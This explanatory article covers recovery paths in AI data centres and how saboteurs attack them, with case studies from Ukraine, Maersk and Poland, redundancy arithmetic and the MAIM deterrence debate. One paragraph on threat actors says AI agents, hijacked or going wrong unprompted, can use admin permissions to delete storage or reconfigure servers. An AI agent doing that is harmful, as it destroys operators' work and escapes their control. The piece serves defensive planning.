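# Recovery paths in AI facilities and how to protect them from sabotage

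## What recovery means in an AI facility

An AI facility is a data centre that trains or runs artificial intelligence models, usually on many thousands of specialised chips working together. Recovery is its return to useful work after a loss of electricity, cooling, machines, data, or control over any of these. Its recovery paths are the equipment, copies, systems and procedures that make this return possible, including batteries and generators, spare pumps and servers, stored copies of data and of unfinished training runs, and sometimes a second site. Engineers mostly design these paths for accidents. Sabotage is deliberate action to stop, slow or degrade a facility or its output. A saboteur can attack the recovery paths as well as the machines they protect, so a fault that would have taken an afternoon to fix may take weeks.

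### From the grid connection to the trained model

Electricity usually arrives from the grid at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (large switches and breakers) routes the current to the halls, where power distribution units feed the racks. When grid power fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), made up of batteries and electronics, carries the load for seconds or minutes while generators start.

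Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat in the machines. In many newer halls, pumps push coolant through plates fixed to the chips and carry the heat to chillers or cooling towers outside. A system's ride-through is how long it keeps working after it loses power or coolant flow. Some of the cooling depends on outside water suppliers. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on the defence of US data centres, estimates that a medium-sized data centre uses about 110 million gallons of water a year and that larger ones use up to 5 million gallons a day. Most of the water systems behind the big American clusters are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with very few IT staff.

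Operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment, runs the power, cooling and fire systems. It deserves separate attention because a working pump may be useless if its controller is disabled.

The chips that do the arithmetic are called accelerators. A large cluster has hundreds of thousands of them, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the policy institute IAPS that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. A fast network connects the accelerators. In training, each chip typically holds part of the work and has to exchange results with others at every step, so one failed server or link can halt a job that spans the whole hall. Storage systems hold the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are saved states from which a training run can resume.

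The management plane consists of the networks, accounts and software that configure and control a facility's machines. It commonly includes a baseboard management controller (BMC) in each server, a small computer that can control the server even when the server is off. Staff need the management plane to restore the facility after a failure, so an intruder who controls it can stop them.

Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. IAPS, writing about theft, describes them as terabyte-scale files that embody hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. Files of this size make recovery easier, because a few drives can hold a spare copy of the most valuable thing the facility makes, though each extra copy gives a thief another target.

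### Failover, restoring and rebuilding

Failover means switching work or supply to a standby that is already in place. It can take a fraction of a second for a battery or hours for a service that moves to another site. It works only if the standby is intact, has enough capacity, and receives the signal to take over.

Restoring from a copy is slower because somebody has to find a copy that the fault or the intruder did not touch and load it onto working machines with working passwords. Repair and rebuilding, where people mend or replace what broke, usually take longest because they depend on parts and on people who can fit them. The wait for AI hardware could be very long. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, claim that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI chips for months or years. They give no calculation for that range, but few would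 dispute that only a handful of companies make these chips.

| Part of the facility | Failover | Restoring from a copy | Repair or rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Second feed, UPS, generators | Controller settings | New transformer or switchgear |
| Cooling | Spare pumps and chillers | Controller settings | New pumps or pipework |
| Accelerators and network | Spare servers, alternative links | Firmware and configuration | New hardware from the maker |
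| Storage | Second live copy | Backups and checkpoints | Collecting data or training again |
| Management plane | Standby control servers | Saved accounts and configuration | Clean installation from nothing |

A serious incident tends to need several kinds of recovery in turn. After a power failure, batteries may keep the control servers running while the training job stops. Generators then start, staff reload the last checkpoint, and over the following week technicians replace the servers that did not come back on.

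Operators set two targets for recovery. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest acceptable time to restore a function. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the most work or data, measured in time, that the operator accepts losing. Suppose a training run has an RTO of eight hours and an RPO of one hour. If a fault stops the run at noon, it must be running again by 8 p.m., from a state saved no earlier than 11 a.m. A run that restarts within twenty minutes from a two-day-old copy meets the RTO but misses the RPO by 47 hours.

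Another set of labels describes how much spare equipment there is. N is the amount the load requires, N+1 adds one unit, and 2N provides a complete second set. For example, if a hall needs four cooling units, N is four, N+1 is five and 2N is eight. An N+1 hall can keep running after losing any one unit, and a 2N hall can keep running after losing an entire set, provided the two sets really are separate.

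The American Security Project holds that a fully fault-tolerant facility needs 2N or 2N+1 across the whole system, including AI hardware. Operators normally apply these labels to power and cooling, and adding a second set of accelerators would duplicate the most expensive part of the building. For the most extreme threats, the think tank looks to standby capacity in other data centres, either in the same region or hundreds of miles away. Such capacity is scarce. According to the think tank, demand for AI computing exceeds supply, and about 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, with limited power as the main constraint on construction.

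### Why recovery matters to a saboteur

A simple measure of damage is the share of capacity lost multiplied by the time for which it is lost:

damage = share of capacity lost × time lost

Lost output is measured in facility-days, where one facility-day is everything the facility would have produced in a day. A total outage of 2 days loses 2 facility-days, while a 10% drop in output lasting 60 days loses 6, three times as much.

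Capacity usually returns in stages, and then the stages add up. A facility that loses everything for 1 day, half its capacity for the next 4 and a tenth for 20 more has lost 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 facility-days. Work that has to be repeated belongs in the sum too. If a training run is down for 2 days and restarts from a state 5 days old, the bill is 7 facility-days even though the lights were off for only 2. (These figures are assumed, and the measure itself is crude. It treats every day as equally valuable, which is wrong for a hospital service or for a developer racing a competitor to a release.)

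The formula shows why a saboteur might target recovery. Suppose an incident knocks out a tenth of a facility. With spares on the shelf, repair might take 5 days, and the loss is half a facility-day. If the saboteur has also ruined the spares, and replacements take 60 days to arrive, the same initial damage leads to a loss of 6 facility-days, twelve times as much. To do about as much harm with the spares intact, the saboteur would need a first strike ten times as large, since stopping the whole facility for 5 days would lose 5 facility-days.

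### Why spare equipment can fail all at once

Redundancy gets its strength from a multiplication that holds only when failures are independent. Suppose a facility has two power paths, and each fails once in every 100 occasions on which the facility calls on it. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000. Now add a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single act disables both. The probability of losing both becomes

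0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011,

which is about 11 in 10,000. Joint failure has become roughly eleven times likelier, although each path is as reliable against ordinary faults as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one event disables several supposedly independent systems together.

Once a shared weakness accounts for most of the risk of losing every recovery path, spending money on more copies of the same equipment reduces that risk very little. Adding a third path of the same quality, vulnerable to the same single act, lowers the chance of losing everything only from about 11 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000. Halving the chance of that act lowers it to about 6 in 10,000 without any new equipment.

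All these probabilities are assumptions for illustration, but the 1 in 1,000 differs from the rest because it depends on an adversary's intentions. Generator failure rates can be estimated from past records, but no such records exist for intentions. An adversary can study the design, look for whatever the two paths share, and wait until one is out of service for maintenance. The chance that a competent attempt takes down both paths together could be close to one.

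Separate recovery paths may share a room, a fuel supplier, a software update, an administrator's account or a manufacturer. American Security Project reports that power distribution units, cooling controllers, building management systems and fire-suppression controls come from a small set of vendors with opaque supply chains, so two paths may well run on the same maker's products. A 2N label doesn't show these shared dependencies, because it describes only the amount of equipment. There is no security standard to fill that gap either, as IAPS found none written specifically for AI data centres.

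### Who the saboteurs might be

States have the widest reach. IAPS names China and Russia as adversaries that may want to sabotage AI systems that support military or industrial projects, and it warns of tampering with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. A state can also work from outside the facility. According to American Security Project, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported in February 2024 that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, aiming to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. In the same campaign, intruders spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts town utility that handles both electricity distribution and drinking water. The utility was not an AI facility, but the case shows that one intrusion can reach both power and water. States can also use open force,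 as Iran did with its drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

Insiders, meaning employees, contractors and technicians with legitimate access, can damage network equipment, alter software or destroy servers, and they often know which spare parts and backups matter most. American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders. Those surveys count breaches in general, so the ratio may not hold for sabotage. The think tank also notes that no US federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. Owners rarely report physical intrusions, according to the think tank, so nobody outside the industry can say how common they are.

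Criminals mostly want money. They usually use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and it reaches office systems, storage and administrator accounts more easily than pumps or transformers. Backups are an obvious target because a victim who can restore their files has much less reason to pay. Protesters and anti-AI groups have other motives and can reach fewer systems. Some have thrown homemade explosives at outdoor equipment, including generators, which are themselves a recovery path.

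AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with their own tools and accounts, are the newest entry on the list. An outsider can take control of an agent, or the agent can go wrong unprompted. RAND, the American research institute, expects AI misbehaviour, from small mistakes to physical damage and disruption, to become a permanent risk for businesses and nations. An agent can do whatever its permissions allow, so one that can delete storage or reconfigure servers has the powers of a human administrator and can use them much faster. Whether the agent "intended" harm makes little difference to the work of restoring the files.

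### The dispute over sabotage as deterrence

For most of these threats, everyone agrees that faster recovery is better. Between rival states the point is contested.

The argument began with *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that no great power would stand by while a rival became the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would sabotage the rival's project, by covertly interfering with training runs or, in the extreme, by physical attack, and the expectation of sabotage could deter all sides from trying to build superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their later defence of the idea, Hendrycks and Khoja say that leading projects are easy to hit because the data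 centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, and security at most laboratories is lax. They hope that MAIM can hold off dangerous development for some years, until states reach an agreement they can verify.

A project that can repair itself is hard to hold off for years. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines an older, related idea, an international agreement with airstrikes on rogue data centres as the last resort. It identifies a key assumption, that successful interdiction forestalls the forbidden system. This assumption matters just as much for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney doubt it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, because a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere.

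The saboteur would then have to strike repeatedly. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether repeated sabotage is viable. Each attack exposes a method and the victim closes the gap, so the stock of workable methods could shrink to zero, which would make the regime unstable in the long run. Viability also depends on recovery time. Suppose a saboteur stops a project once every 30 days, an assumed and very generous rate. If recovery takes 3 days, the project loses a tenth of its time and the threat of sabotage is a nuisance. If recovery takes 27 days, the project loses nine tenths of its time and has more or less stopped, so the threat may deter.

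Those who favour quick recovery think it makes sabotage less attractive, since an attack that gains only three days is hardly worth the risk of a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States disperse, conceal, defend and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can expect a first strike to work. He argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War, when peace rested on nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. MAIM would instead keep each side permanently ready to attack first, based on uncertain intelligence about the other's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise aims to deter conflict over AI partly by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

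The opposing case is that if an AI project can withstand sabotage, rivals are left with only violent ways to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on a series of escalating responses that starts with covert interference. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects could resist cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, a situation it considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and they expect a race between opaque, heavily hardened projects to end in panic. As a precedent for states limiting their own protection, Barnett and Scher point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences because they might undermine nuclear deterrence.

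How much the length of a recovery matters depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr assumes that it would come in many small, uneven steps, so that no single week would be worth a war, though he concedes that a single sharp threshold could change this. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a point at which AI systems take over AI research and one country pulls far ahead within months or years. A rival would then care a great deal whether an attack caused a delay of two days or sixty. Neither side can show that it is right, and Barnett and Scher say they are considerably uncertain whether such a regime is likely or would be stable.

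The case against recovery is weakest for a single facility. Barnett and Scher observe that the regime needs security strong enough to keep AI capabilities from non-state groups but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other. Recovery paths are hard to tune that finely. A clean backup restores a training run whether a foreign service, a disgruntled engineer or a faulty agent wiped the original, so an operator who left it weak to reassure a rival government would also be less able to recover from the other two. Hendrycks and Khoja's objection applies more strongly to hidden sites, underground halls and duplicate clusters, which a rival could plausibly see as preparation to keep racing despite an attack. It hardly applies to tested generators, spare pumps and protected backups, which any operator would want for ordinary faults.

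## How past saboteurs obstructed recovery

In several well-documented cases, mostly in the electricity sector, attackers have targeted recovery as well as production. Depending on the case, they removed backup supply, remote control of equipment, stored copies, or the operator's reasons to trust a system that was running again. A remedy that worked in one case would often have helped little in another.

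| Case | What the victim lost | What hindered recovery | How long it took | What made recovery possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Power for about 225,000 customers | Dead backup supplies, ruined links to substations, wiped computers | Up to 6 hours for power, almost a year for automation | Crews who could work the breakers by hand |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Power in and around Kyiv | Loss of control at a substation, deleted files | Just over an hour | Manual operation, and errors in the attackers' code |
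| Maersk, 2017 | Most of its office computers and servers | No backup of the servers that held its user accounts | 10 days for most machines, nearly 2 months for some software | One intact server in Ghana |
| Poland, 2025 | Remote control of at least 30 wind and solar farms; a turbine at a heat plant | Ruined controllers at unstaffed sites | The farms kept generating throughout | Generation that did not depend on the remote link |

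### Backup supply and remote control

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers at their substations. At one company, staff watched the cursors move across their screens. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American power industry's threat-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute, counts at least 27 substations and says the true number is probably higher. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), written for the US Department of Energy, counts over 50.

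Opening the breakers was enough to cause the blackout. E-ISAC and SANS call this the primary attack and distinguish it from the intruders' other actions, which mostly made the blackout harder to end. The intruders had scheduled uninterruptible power supplies to switch off so that the offices and server rooms in at least one company would also lose power. They wiped workstations and servers, and corrupted the firmware (the built-in software) of the converters that carry commands from the control room to the substations.

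The loss of the converters prolonged the recovery most. Even if the operators had restored every workstation within an hour, their commands could not have reached the breakers. E-ISAC and SANS call this "blowing the bridges" and judged the converters beyond repair.

*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), assesses that the intruders wiped systems, corrupted firmware and disconnected uninterruptible power supplies in an attempt to interfere with restoration. The US team relied on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations and could not independently review the technical evidence. E-ISAC and SANS had malware samples and some logs, and they rate the attack as confirmed. They are less sure about the purpose of the thousands of calls that blocked one company's call centre. At first the calls seemed intended to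 hide the extent of the outage from the operators, but E-ISAC and SANS later thought it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate customers, so the calls may not have been aimed at recovery.

Power returned within six hours because people drove to the substations. The networks still had Soviet-era manual controls, according to E&E News, which quotes a senior American official's explanation: "It was the folks who got in trucks and knew where to go". Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, object to treating the six hours as a success for the defence. The operators happened to know how to run the grid by hand, because they had always done so after lightning strikes and equipment failures. (Both men also worked on the E-ISAC and SANS study, and Lee now runs Dragos, a company that sells industrial security, so theirs is not an independent check.)

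Automation took far longer to return than power. More than two months after the attack, the distributors still could not operate the breakers remotely, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Lee and Conway say the loss lasted almost a year, more than a thousand times as long as the blackout. Customers had power for most of this time, but the companies needed people to do work that had previously been done by remote control. Measuring recovery only by the hours until output returns would miss this kind of loss.

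To prepare for this kind of damage, E-ISAC and SANS recommend that operators work out how many spare converters and similar devices they would need, keep securely stored copies of control files and firmware, and be able to rebuild their computers from nothing, which they call a "cyber blackstart". CISA adds that operators should plan for the possibility that the control system may be actively working against the plant's safe operation, which ordinary disaster plans don't cover.

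Ten years later, attackers again cut the links between operators and their equipment, in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, covers coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025 on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The attacks came during a cold spell with snowstorms. CERT Polska considers them purely destructive and compares them to arson.

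At the farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that link each site to the grid operator. This ended remote control of the sites, which have no staff, but the farms kept producing electricity. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska energetyka pod pręgierzem cyberzagrożenia. Jak doszło do ataku?* (2026), a newspaper account of CERT Polska's findings, adds that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped. It also reports that companies in this sector commonly use the same accounts and passwords at many sites, a practice that exposes separate farms to a common-cause failure.

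The heating plant came closer to a serious loss. Suspicious activity there dated back to March–July 2025, and the attackers had obtained privileged accounts before they tried to wipe the plant's internal network. Security software on the plant's computers recognised the wiping program and blocked it, according to Rzeczpospolita. We can therefore learn a good deal from this case about what the attackers wanted, but because the wipe was blocked, there is almost no evidence of how quickly such a plant can rebuild.

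In February 2026, Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reported that the attackers had failed to affect energy generation or distribution. In August, after an investigation of more than three months, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that a second heat and power plant had also been attacked in December 2025. The attackers stopped a turbine at the plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 residents, according to Money.pl's *Tak zatrzymali turbinę w polskiej elektrociepłowni. Pierwszy taki atak. Jest raport* (2026). Because the public learned only after more than seven months that the attacks had reached generating equipment, first accounts of sabotage deserve some caution, including those of the other cases here.

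### Copies

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread around the world from a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but it destroyed data permanently because the attackers had no working way to unlock the files, even for victims who paid. The Danish shipping company Maersk was among the worst hit.

Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (*Wired*, 2018) describes how Maersk recovered. The company had backups, a few days old, of most of its servers, but none of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 servers that held its user accounts and determined who could access what. Each domain controller kept a copy of the others' data, but NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected from the network before the malware arrived. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried it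 to England on a hard drive.

Maersk's case is probably the clearest example of the difference between a second live copy and a backup. Its live copies protected it against the failure of any one server, but they were all online and all alike, so the same program destroyed them within a short time. The only copy that survived did so because a power cut had happened to take it offline. An immutable backup, which nobody can change or delete for a set period, provides the same protection by design.

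Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Volumes fell by only 20% in the meantime, because employees handled the work by hand. By the measure of the previous section, this makes a loss of

0.2 × 10 days = 2 days' volume,

which is remarkably little for a company that had lost most of its computers. Greenberg's account is less tidy than the chairman's, as some of the staff worked for nearly two months to rebuild the software. Maersk put the cost at 250 to 300 million dollars.

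The Maersk case is weak evidence that the attackers meant to obstruct recovery. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and its evident target was Ukraine. Nobody has shown that the attackers considered Maersk's domain controllers. Malware that destroys everything it can reach will also destroy the online copies, whether or not its makers were thinking about recovery.

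Ransomware criminals much more clearly intend to obstruct recovery, because their income depends on it. Tom Meurs and colleagues studied ransomware cases from Dutch police files and found that victims with recoverable backups were far less likely to pay. CISA warns in its public ransomware guidance that most variants try to find any backups within reach and delete or encrypt them. CISA does not say there how often they succeed.

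Figures on how often attackers sabotage backups come mainly from companies that sell security or backup products. Sophos, a security vendor, surveyed 2,974 IT and security professionals whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year for its 2024 report, *The Impact of Compromised Backups on Ransomware Outcomes*. In the survey, 94% said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of the attempts succeeded, which implies that about 54% of all the victims (0.94 × 0.57) lost at least some of their backups. Of the organisations with compromised backups, 26% recovered within a week, compared with 46% of those whose backups survived. Veeam, which sells backup software, reported in 2025 that attackers had targeted the backups of 89% of the victims it surveyed.

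Both surveys indicate that attackers routinely target backups, and CISA's warning and the Dutch finding are consistent with this. The exact percentages are less certain, because respondents may not know what the intruders tried, and organisations that stopped an attack early are less likely to count themselves as victims. The gap in recovery times is also hard to interpret, since organisations that lost their backups may have had worse security in general and might have recovered slowly anyway. Neither survey reports separate results for AI developers.

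### Trust in a restored system

A year after the first attack on Ukraine's grid, a second one shut down a substation outside Kyiv at 23:53 on 17 December 2016, cutting power to parts of the city and the surrounding region. The national transmission company switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018), a researcher at Dragos. Full restoration took about 75 minutes, making the outage shorter than the one in 2015.

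Slowik later came to think that the attackers caused the outage to prepare for more serious damage. Their malware, known as CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer, could open breakers and delete files that the operators needed for recovery. The attackers had also brought a tool to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes his reasoning that if the relays were disabled when the operators restored power, a surge could damage the transmission equipment. The operators would then have caused the damage themselves by restoring power quickly, and the outage might have lasted for months.

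The tool failed because of errors in its code, and the attackers reached fewer control systems than they had intended. Slowik therefore inferred their aim from what they tried to do and in what order. He concedes that other safeguards might have prevented the damage even if the tool had worked. Two years earlier, Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* had left open the possibility that the whole attack was a proof of concept. In its summary of the reassessment, Dragos still refers only to the "most-likely intention". That caution seems about right. The relay tool is hard to explain unless the attackers cared about what would happen after the blackout began, but nobody can say whether they expected physical damage or only hoped for it.

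If Slowik is right, a fast recovery in Kyiv would have been dangerous, because the operators had no particular reason to doubt the relays. Recovery plans usually treat speed as good in itself, and the recovery time objective rewards it. But a facility that meets its objective by restarting before anyone has checked its protective systems may lose equipment. Restoring data without checking it carries a similar risk. Intruders were inside the Ukrainian distributors' networks for at least six months before the 2015 attack, so a backup from that period could have contained whatever they had changed.

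### How MITRE classes these attacks

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders have done in real attacks. It groups their methods ("techniques") by aim ("tactics"). One version covers ordinary computer networks (Enterprise) and another covers industrial control systems (ICS).

In the Enterprise version, the most relevant technique is Inhibit System Recovery, which covers deleting or disabling anything that would help restore a damaged computer, such as automatic snapshots and backups. MITRE lists it separately from destroying the data itself. A ransomware group that deletes the backups and then encrypts the files has used two techniques, and a defender can look for each.

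The industrial version of MITRE's framework has a whole tactic, Inhibit Response Function, for acts that keep safety systems, protective devices and human operators from responding to a fault. Idaho National Laboratory found 21 techniques in the 2015 attack and placed 8 of them under this tactic, including corrupted firmware, blocked commands and data destruction. (MITRE lists one of the 8, loss of control, as an Impact technique instead.) The 2016 relay tool also belongs under Inhibit Response Function.

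Idaho National Laboratory's mapping places ten of the 21 techniques before the blackout, and the laboratory identified 34 signs that staff had a fair chance of noticing during the preceding 575 days. For the Kyiv attack, the laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* counts 353 such signs over 300 days. The two campaigns were fairly similar, so the tenfold difference probably reflects finer counting more than clumsier attackers, and all of the signs are easier to see in hindsight. Still, attackers who want to obstruct a recovery have to learn how the victim recovers, which takes time, and someone may notice them while they do it.

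ATT&CK is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of risk. It records methods but not the delay they cause, so wiping a log and ruining a converter each count as one technique, even if replacing the converter takes months. It also covers only computer intrusions, so it omits physical sabotage that obstructs recovery, such as draining a fuel tank or smashing a crate of spare parts.

### From power grids to AI facilities

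AI facilities most resemble past targets in their plant equipment. Their staff manage breakers, pumps and UPS units over a network, much as the Ukrainian distributors did. Lee and Conway name data centres among the places where PIPEDREAM, a toolkit for attacking industrial equipment, could work. Their warning is plausible, but investigators found PIPEDREAM before anyone had used it, and Lee's company sells protection against such tools. Differences between sites used to protect them, because attackers had to prepare for each one separately. That protection weakens as operators standardise their equipment, particularly when a company builds a dozen nearly identical data centres.

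An AI facility that lost its management plane, as Maersk lost its domain controllers, could be unable to use its accelerators and checkpoints even if they were intact.

Manual operation would only partly help an AI facility recover. A technician can close a breaker or start a pump by hand where the design allows it, but nobody can coordinate a training run across tens of thousands of accelerators by hand, the way Maersk's employees took orders without their computers. Dark Reading's *First Malware Designed Solely for Electric Grids Caused 2016 Ukraine Outage* reports an estimate that an attack like the one in Kyiv could black out an American area for up to two days, because American substations are more automated. An AI facility is more automated still, so recovering from a similar attack would probably take longer than the six hours it took in Ukraine in 2015.

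Training also differs because it builds on earlier work. When the power returned in Ukraine, customers could carry on more or less where they had stopped, but a saboteur who spoils a training run's recent checkpoints can also destroy work done before the attack.

Some differences favour the AI facility. A distributor has to restore power in December whether or not the intruders have left, because people could freeze without it. A developer can usually leave a training run stopped for some days while staff check the relays, the accounts and the copies, although this loses time and money. A facility that runs AI services for hospitals has less freedom to wait. Large data centres also have people on site, unlike the Polish farms.

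The cases are also a narrow sample. Western governments have attributed all four to Russia. The UK and the EU blamed the Polish attacks on the FSB, Russia's security service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security companies ESET and Dragos had earlier linked them to a different Russian group with moderate confidence. The targets were Ukraine and one of its main supporters, and Maersk was a bystander. The cases show that a capable state will attack recovery during a conflict. They are little help in estimating how often this happens, since a failed attempt may never become public, and no help in predicting whether states would treat AI facilities the same way. A state that wanted to delay a rival's AI project, as the deterrence theorists of the previous section imagine, would have a stronger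 reason to attack recovery than the attackers in Ukraine had, because delay would be its whole purpose.

No attack is publicly confirmed to have deliberately targeted the recovery systems of an AI facility. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres hit whole sites. The protesters' homemade explosives threatened generators, which stand outside within reach of a person at the fence, but there is no public evidence that the throwers chose them because they were the backup supply.

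## Mapping recovery paths and setting recovery targets

An inventory of Maersk's backups would have looked reassuring in 2017, because it would not have shown that the company needed a domain controller to use them. Maersk would have needed a dependency map, a record of everything each recovery path relies on, to see this gap in advance.

### Drawing the map

The map starts from functions, because a facility can have plenty of working equipment and still be unable to do its job. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, provides a first list by dividing an AI data centre into zones for computing, data storage, access (where users and outside data come in) and management. As in the supercomputing centres the scheme is based on, the management zone holds the administrators' accounts, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines,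 and the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. The draft leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the suppliers and the staff to a separate project, so whoever draws the map has to add them.

For each function, the mapper then answers five questions:

1. By which path does the function return?
2. What does that path need in the way of power, network, accounts, encryption keys, people and suppliers?
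3. What does each of those things need in turn?
4. Who can change the path or switch it off?
5. What does the path share with the system it backs up?

The third question is asked again of each answer until the answer is something that works by itself, such as a charged battery or a technician with a metal key. Plans written for accidents often skip the fourth question because a pump can break regardless of who has permission to control it, but the question is essential when planning for sabotage. Anyone who can switch off both a system and its backup is a shared dependency, including contractors and AI agents with administrator permissions.

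Drawings and inventories contain only some of the answers to these questions. The people who would carry out the recovery usually know the rest, for example that a supplier has to unlock a certain controller over the phone. The answers also go out of date. Meta tracks its software's dependencies continuously and still warns that "the map is not the territory" (Meta, 2023), so facilities have to check their maps in drills. A finished map would also show a saboteur where to strike, so few people should have access to it. At least one copy should be readable when the network is down.

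### Circular dependencies

A circular dependency exists when the tool needed for recovery depends on what has failed. Two large accidental outages show how easily even very capable operators overlook one.

On 4 October 2021 Facebook's services disappeared from the internet for about six hours, according to Richard's conference talk *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022). Facebook (2021) explained the next day that, during routine maintenance, a command meant to measure spare network capacity had disconnected all of its data centres from one another. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers still worked, but they were designed to withdraw from the internet whenever they could not reach a data centre, which is sensible when one site has a bad connection. Because every site lost its connection at once, all of the servers withdrew,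 and other computers could not look up Facebook's addresses.

The loss of DNS broke many of the tools that engineers would have used to diagnose the fault. Their normal access to the data centres was down, and so was the out-of-band network, a separate connection kept for emergencies. Facebook does not explain why the emergency connection failed too, which is what someone mapping recovery paths would most want to know. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them further. Facebook considers better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That seems reasonable, but an operator can avoid some of the delay, without weakening physical security, by rehearsing how the repair crew gets in.

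The second outage began at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025 in us-east-1, the northern Virginia region of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a software fault emptied the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. For safety, AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updates these records, each in its own availability zone. The fault occurred when one copy, which was running slowly, installed an outdated DNS plan and another copy then deleted that plan as obsolete, removing every address from the record. The automation could not repair the record, so people had to do it manually.

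Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes, but some of their own internal tools also needed the database. They made temporary repairs that got key tools working by 1:15 a.m., and restored the DNS record at 2:25. Some customers could not sign in to the AWS console, even to manage work in other regions, so a customer who planned to move work to another region during an outage could have been unable to do so. An equipment list would have shown that AWS's support centre had a backup in another region. The centre did switch regions as designed, but it then received invalid account data from another system and locked out legitimate users.

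Meta has since worked on the problem. It runs its services with an orchestrator, a program that starts and stops other programs. In an early test of shutting down a whole region, the orchestrator received its own shutdown signal and stopped before it had finished stopping everything else. Starting from cold is harder, because the orchestrator needs several services that only it can start. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes two remedies. Automated tests look for such circular dependencies before new software goes into use, and a separate recovery kit can start the core services without the orchestrator in case the tests miss something. Meta says it has solved the problem, and it has some evidence for this, because it has cut the power to large working regions and brought them back.

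### Restart overload

Machines that stopped together tend to need power, data and network connections at the same time when they restart. During Facebook's 2021 outage, power use at individual data centres dropped by tens of megawatts. The company feared that restoring service all at once could damage electrical systems and cause new crashes, so its engineers raised the load gradually, as they had practised in drills.

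AWS had more trouble. Each of its physical servers needs a valid lease, a short-term registration with a management system, before it can accept new work. The leases expired while the database was unavailable. When the database returned, the management system tried to renew them all at once, which took so long that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue.

Lease renewals can keep failing indefinitely when too many servers apply at once. Suppose, for example, that a system can renew 1,000 leases a minute and each attempt expires after 5 minutes. If 20,000 servers apply together and the system divides its capacity equally among them, each renewal needs 20 minutes. Every attempt expires after 5 minutes, and the system starts again with no leases renewed. If it admits 4,000 servers at a time, still renewing 1,000 leases a minute, each group finishes in 4 minutes and all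 20,000 servers are back after 5 × 4 = 20 minutes.

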